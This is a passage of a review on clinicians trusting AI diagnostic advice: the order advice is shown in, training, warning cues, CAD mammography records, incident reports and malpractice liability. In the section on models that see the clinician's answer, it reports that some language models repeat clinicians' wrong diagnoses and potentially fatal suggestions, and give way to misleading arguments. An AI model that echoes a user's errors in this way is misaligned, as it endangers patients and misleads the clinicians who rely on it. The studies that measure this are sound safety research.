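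Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results "clear evidence" for working human-first, because more participants were "deferential" when the AI's advice came first. Deferential participants were those who were never right when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, their share was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, in the group that saw written explanations.

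That rise amounts to three or four people. The researchers spread the 153 physicians over eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, so one lucky answer could change how a physician was classified. In the human-first order, the physicians given written explanations also had the lowest share of deferential participants, which left the most room for a rise. The result is worth testing in a larger experiment before any clinic redesigns its work around it.

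Older evidence from radiology points in the same direction. Computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI, marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and radiologists can see the marks from the start or only after their own reading. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which radiologists who saw the marks from the start read faster than those without the software, but missed more disease. The study compared early marks with no marks, though, so it doesn't show that later marks would have been safer.

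The results of a trial designed to compare the two orders favour showing the AI's analysis first, if anything. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on both. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

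The physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's later improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions affect a patient most, but they carried only 4 of the 19 marks for each case, so the advantage was about a third of a mark.

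Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the advice, and the AI did better than physicians working alone. Under those conditions, an order that makes physicians follow the AI more will usually raise their scores, whether or not they check anything. The trial is some evidence for AI-first where the AI is clearly more accurate than its users, but it can't show which order protects them when the AI is wrong. Even in this trial, consulting the AI sometimes did harm. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

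### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

Having the clinician answer first creates a new problem if her answer goes into a language model along with the case. Suppose the physician had wrongly settled on pneumonia and typed this into the system. If the model then ranks pneumonia first because she mentioned it, she will mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found signs that the physician's answers influenced the AI's. When the AI went second, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first, even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers.

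Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's notes attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. One set of notes imitated an expert's and included the right diagnosis. The other imitated those of an inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed next steps that could delay care or injure the patient.

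The models listed the right diagnosis more often when given the expert's notes, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and less often when given the misleading notes, by an average of 5.4 points. The gain is larger than the loss, but most of it goes to clinicians who don't need it, because their notes already contain the right diagnosis and they learn little when the model repeats it. A clinician who has missed the diagnosis needs the model to supply it, and her notes make that less likely.

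The models behind these averages also differed widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with the misleading notes, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a hospital would have to test the model and setting it plans to use.

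Lopez and colleagues also tested some remedies. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models they tried, without losing the benefit of the expert's notes. They also ran the model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but it would also discard good suggestions that appear in only a few runs.

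These simulations don't show how many harmful suggestions would have reached a patient, because no clinicians acted on the models' answers. They do suggest a simple change to the human-first order, which is to have the software store the physician's answer, send the model only the case, and then show her both answers. She still commits before seeing the advice, and the model's first analysis is independent of hers. But this protects only the first reply. When the simulated clinicians went on to argue with the models, some models changed their answers easily and others hardly did, and misleading arguments could sway even models that otherwise kept their answers.

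### Making clinicians think first

Asking for an answer before showing the advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

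These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a hospital that let its staff choose the version they liked best would probably get the least protective one. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't. Clinicians may well be more like the first group, though perhaps not when they are tired near the end of a night shift.

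The evidence from clinicians is indirect. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, all 92 radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. They clicked it in 84% of cases, usually in the second half of the time they spent on the images, so most had time to form a view first. Their classifications were still right only 28% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 78% when it was right. Some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder, and nobody saw the suggestions from the start, so we don't know whether the button helped.

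Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is a stronger form of forcing than clicking a button, but wrong advice can still mislead people who do it. The physicians who used CORA answered first but still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the system wrongly disagreed. The students in Wuhan also recorded their estimates first. Neither experiment had an AI-first group, so the losses might have been larger without this step.

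Giving radiologists more time may not stop them from accepting wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment, they took an average of 79 seconds across all cases, 89 seconds when they overrode a wrong suggestion and chose the right category, and 113 seconds when they followed a suggestion that exaggerated the problem. These times may reflect the difficulty of the images more than the quality of the radiologists' thinking. A forced pause could help radiologists find the flaw in a suggestion, but it could also give them time to convince themselves that the suggestion is right.

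A forcing step also has to make clinicians think about the patient. In Jabbour's experiment with withheld scores, clinicians ticked a box and still missed needed treatments. People can tick a box without thinking about what it says. Writing "heart failure, because his ankles are swollen" takes a few seconds longer, but a physician can hardly do it without considering the patient.

### Does training help?

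The most relevant trial of physicians with AI training is discouraging, although it did not test the training itself. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from descriptions and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

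The gap between the two groups was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with error-free advice. The 14-point gap is an average over all six patients. If the errors affected only the three patients they concerned, the gap for those patients was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap for those three patients could have been around 40 points among participants who did, though part of it may be the benefit of good advice.

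Bad advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it. The training may still have helped, but all 44 had taken it, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. To test its effect, researchers would have to choose at random which physicians took the course before the experiment and which took it afterwards.

Two other studies also lacked an untrained group, so the effect of training is unknown. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians, all with AI training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students all heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. They were more accurate with the chatbot.

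Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested something like a very short training course. They randomly assigned radiologists to watch a video about the benefits of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or to watch no video, before reading the mammograms. They found no significant difference in errors between these groups. The heatmaps and the chart of influential features in the same experiment made no significant difference either.

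With 92 radiologists in seven groups, or about 13 in each, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The radiologists also rarely used the chart, opening it for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they had it. Still, the result for the warning video fits Skitka's finding that students followed a faulty aid even after the experimenters had told them it could fail. After a general warning, a radiologist still doesn't know which of the 30 suggestions to distrust.

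### A warning about each answer

The team in Pakistan next tried giving physicians that kind of specific warning, in a trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients from case descriptions, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation. The researchers derived the rating and the light by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

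The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three patients with flawed advice, the gain on those patients averaged about 15 points. But the 7.6 points are an average over patients with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject some good recommendations.

Qazi and colleagues call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also gives physicians new information. A physician who followed it would do well whenever the three other models detected the error, without thinking harder about the patient. That could still be useful. However, other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake a strong model makes by itself, because language models may well fail on the same difficult cases. A green light beside a wrong answer would then give physicians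 another reason to believe it.

### What the changes cost

The human-first order takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Only the second difference was significant. For 20 patients, the added time would be 19 to 31 minutes. These physicians had to write out three diagnoses with evidence and next steps, so recording one provisional diagnosis should take much less time.

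| Change | Cost | Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers first | About a minute a case, less for a short answer | Perhaps fewer people who always follow the AI | Possibly a smaller benefit from good advice |
| Model does not see the clinician's answer | No extra time for clinicians | Avoids copied errors in simulations; no test with clinicians | Model loses the help of good notes |
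| Advice appears after a click or a delay | Some time, and poor ratings from users | Less over-reliance among lay people; unknown for clinicians | Unknown for clinicians |
| AI course | 20 hours per physician | Flawed advice still did harm; effect of the course unknown | Unknown |
| Video about AI's pitfalls | One viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Three more models to run for each case | Higher scores overall | Not separated from wrong advice |

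None of these experiments shows clinicians accepting wrong advice less often while accepting right advice just as often. The traffic light is the most promising option, and hiding the clinician's answer from the model is the cheapest. Training is the most expensive, and hospitals should not count on it to make up for a system that leads people to believe wrong answers.

Recording clinicians' first answers is also useful regardless of these results. Once a hospital knows its patients' final diagnoses, it can calculate how often its own clinicians reject right advice and accept wrong advice, and so find out which problem it needs to fix.

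## Has this harm been seen outside experiments?

Wrong advice from software has led clinicians to treat real patients for conditions they did not have. It is much less clear whether explanations have made such errors more or less common, because none of the studies of working systems described here compared patients whose clinicians saw only the advice with patients whose clinicians also saw a reason for it.

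The most direct evidence of harm from advice involves software that reads ECGs. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a program had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. Some of these clinicians might have made the same error without the program.

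### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, has the longest record. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008, they used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

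A CAD mark works as a very simple explanation because it shows where the software found something suspicious. But the mark is also the advice, so radiologists never received one without the other. CAD's history therefore shows what happened when radiologists worked with marked images for years, but not how much the marks mattered as explanations.

Early reading tests were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a mammogram that was originally judged negative. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. They also recalled more of the healthy women, 16.9% without CAD and 23.9% with it.

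This works out at about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. But a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If CAD changed both rates by the same amount in screening, radiologists would recall about 140 more healthy women for each extra cancer they found.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) analysed 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read in clinical practice between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

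| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers caught, radiologists who read both with and without CAD | 83.3% | 89.6% |

CAD did not measurably improve any of these figures. Radiologists using it found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it), but they did not find more invasive cancers.

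The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD, and the difference is statistically significant, but it is still weak evidence of harm. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, that would include about 230 cancers, so the 6-point gap amounts to roughly 15 cancers. The radiologists also used CAD at some sites and not at others, and the women at those sites may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result.

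If CAD did cause radiologists to miss cancers, it most likely did so by leaving those cancers unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite a reading study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. The ten readers in Nottingham also missed more of the cancers that a newer AI tool failed to flag.

Nearly all the marks that did appear were false alarms. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD helped radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, it would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists had to dismiss almost every mark, which may have made it easier to dismiss one on a real cancer.

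In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) report a more favourable result from a large trial. One reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, which is useful where a second radiologist is hard to find. But the trial did not test one reader without CAD, so we can't tell from it how much CAD improved a single reader's performance.

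Today's AI is far more accurate than the CAD software of 2003 to 2009, so CAD's record is a poor guide to how many cancers radiologists will find with current tools. It is more useful for judging how far to trust a reading test. Modern trials of AI in mammography or of sepsis alerts can show whether a system helps patients, but to isolate the explanation's effect they would need a group that receives the AI's advice without an explanation.

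### Incident reports

The FDA has come close to warning about over-reliance on stroke-imaging software, which looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the agency wrote that real-world information suggested providers may not know the software is only for prioritizing scans. It reminded them that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that the software may not check every artery.

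The letter warns of possible misdiagnosis, injury and death, but it gives no number of cases and does not use the term "over-reliance". It mostly describes the danger of trusting the absence of a flag, which comes with no explanation.

Reports of individual incidents are harder to interpret. The FDA collects them from manufacturers, health professionals and patients in a database called MAUDE. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 reports about AI devices, in which problems with how people used the devices, or what they used them for, were more likely to harm patients than other problems.

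Recalls seem to show a similar pattern. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The most commonly reported problem was "usage", a code for not using a device as its manufacturer expected. It applied to 12 of the recalled devices, while software problems applied to 11 and output problems to 10.

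Ren and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that usage problems most often triggered recalls. The researchers counted any problem ever reported for a device, whether or not it led to the recall. A device could also have several problems, and 22 of the recalled devices had no matching report or safety notice. Usage problems led by only 12 to 11, a difference too small to mean much.

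"Usage" is a much broader category than over-reliance. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a home blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events, many of them attributed to user error in the reports. In one case, the user had inserted an expired test strip. The paper also notes that it is often unclear from the database whether an event was related to the AI.

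Over-reliance could also be common and still rarely appear in such reports. Karraz and Shahin suggest that when an AI fails to flag a disease and the clinician misses it too, the hospital will record a clinician's oversight and not mention the AI. They have no data on this, but it is plausible. An explanation's part in an error would be even harder to detect. An investigator would have to know what was on the screen and whether the clinician would have rejected the same advice without the explanation, which even the clinician may not know.

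The lack of reports that blame explanations is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless. It is also no evidence that they do harm.

### Do vignette studies exaggerate the harm?

Experiments that use descriptions of patients instead of real patients may exaggerate the harm in several ways. The simplest is that the AI's advice is wrong too often. In the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, it was wrong for one patient in two. If a hospital's system is wrong for one patient in 20, the average harm per patient will be about a tenth as large, provided that clinicians respond to each error in the same way.

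Participants in experiments are also usually seeing the system for the first time. With months of practice, the optometrists at Moorfields might have learned that the overlay often coloured in harmless spots. But familiarity does not always help. When Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, the results were no better.

A vignette also leaves out most of what happens around a decision. The emergency physician can listen to the man's lungs, ask how he slept and call a colleague. If she wrongly gives him antibiotics for pneumonia, his blood tests or response to treatment may reveal the mistake the next day. In an experiment, the wrong diagnosis counts as final, but on a ward it may be corrected before it does much damage. Participants also have less reason to check carefully when no patient can be hurt, just as people in the maze experiments accepted more wrong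 suggestions when less was at stake.

There are equally good reasons to think that experiments understate the harm. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Most experiments reverse all of these conditions. Participants do one task without interruption, usually without a strict time limit, and the system soon makes enough mistakes for them to notice. They also know they are being studied, so they may be looking for a trick.

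Experiments probably exaggerate the average harm per patient, because real systems are wrong less often, but experiments may well understate how likely a tired clinician is to accept any particular wrong answer. A hospital with a very accurate system could therefore have few errors, with clinicians catching hardly any of them.

A clinician in a hurry may not read an explanation, and an unread explanation can neither help her find an error nor persuade her to accept one. The radiologists studied by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, for example, rarely opened their chart of influential features. Long explanations may therefore have less effect in practice than in experiments, though a patch of colour on the image is hard to ignore.

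A hospital could measure an explanation's effect directly by giving every clinician the AI's advice, randomizing for each patient whether the explanation appears too, and comparing the clinicians' decisions with the final diagnoses. This would be ethical as long as nobody knew which display was safer. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a 5-point rise in how often clinicians accept wrong advice takes about 1,500 decisions about wrong advice in each group, or about 15,000 patients per group if the AI is right 90% of the time. A single department is unlikely to notice a difference of this size from experience.

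### The legal risk of overruling the AI

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a radiologist at work can be sued for disagreeing with the AI, and this may affect how she treats its advice.

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, researchers including Michael Bernstein of Brown University and Michael Bruno of Penn State described a hypothetical malpractice case to 282 mock jurors. In the case, a radiologist had disagreed with an AI that correctly flagged an abnormality. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

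The second reading apparently made the radiologist look more careful, although it did not save the patient. Clinicians might therefore gain some legal protection by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice and then reviewing it, even if this does little for their accuracy. According to AJMC (2026), the study cannot predict the outcome of real cases, and a second reading may not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

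Earlier research by Bernstein's team compared how mock jurors judged radiologists who disagreed with an AI and radiologists who agreed with it. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bettelheim reports in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% did when it had flagged a missed lung cancer. Both percentages were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

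Bernstein says that a radiologist who misses an abnormality could be worse off if an AI correctly found it than if no AI was used. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

An older experiment by Tobia and colleagues fits this pattern. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that potential jurors were surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI. If that is right, following the AI is legally safer than overruling it.

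Hindsight makes this imbalance worse. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm has no injured patient to sue her, so juries see only the disagreements in which the AI was right and don't learn how often she was. She can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags something, and Bernstein worries that this will lead to unnecessary tests, higher costs and anxious patients. The extra scans would also catch some diseases that radiologists now miss, so the pressure to order them is not purely harmful where clinicians reject too much good advice.

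Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real trials, which include expert witnesses and cross-examination. Bettelheim also reports that AI has few legal precedents in fields like radiology. But doctors may respond to the liability risk they perceive before any court has ruled on it. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

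A persuasive explanation could make disagreeing even riskier. Suppose the emergency physician rejects "Pneumonia, 84%" and the man turns out to have pneumonia. If the hospital's records contain only the prediction, she can say that it gave her little to go on. If they also contain a paragraph about his temperature and the shadow in his lung, a lawyer can ask her why she dismissed each point. If she expects that question, she may accept the advice even when she doubts it, so an explanation could increase over-reliance without changing what she believes.

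This is an inference, because none of the juror studies described here varied the explanation. The opposite effect is also possible, since a heatmap that marks a pacemaker would give the physician a documented reason for rejecting the advice, and jurors might blame her less for rejecting it. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same missed diagnosis with no AI explanation, a convincing one or an obviously poor one. They would also need to test clinicians, by telling half of them that the hospital will keep the AI's explanation on file and comparing how often the two halves accept wrong advice.
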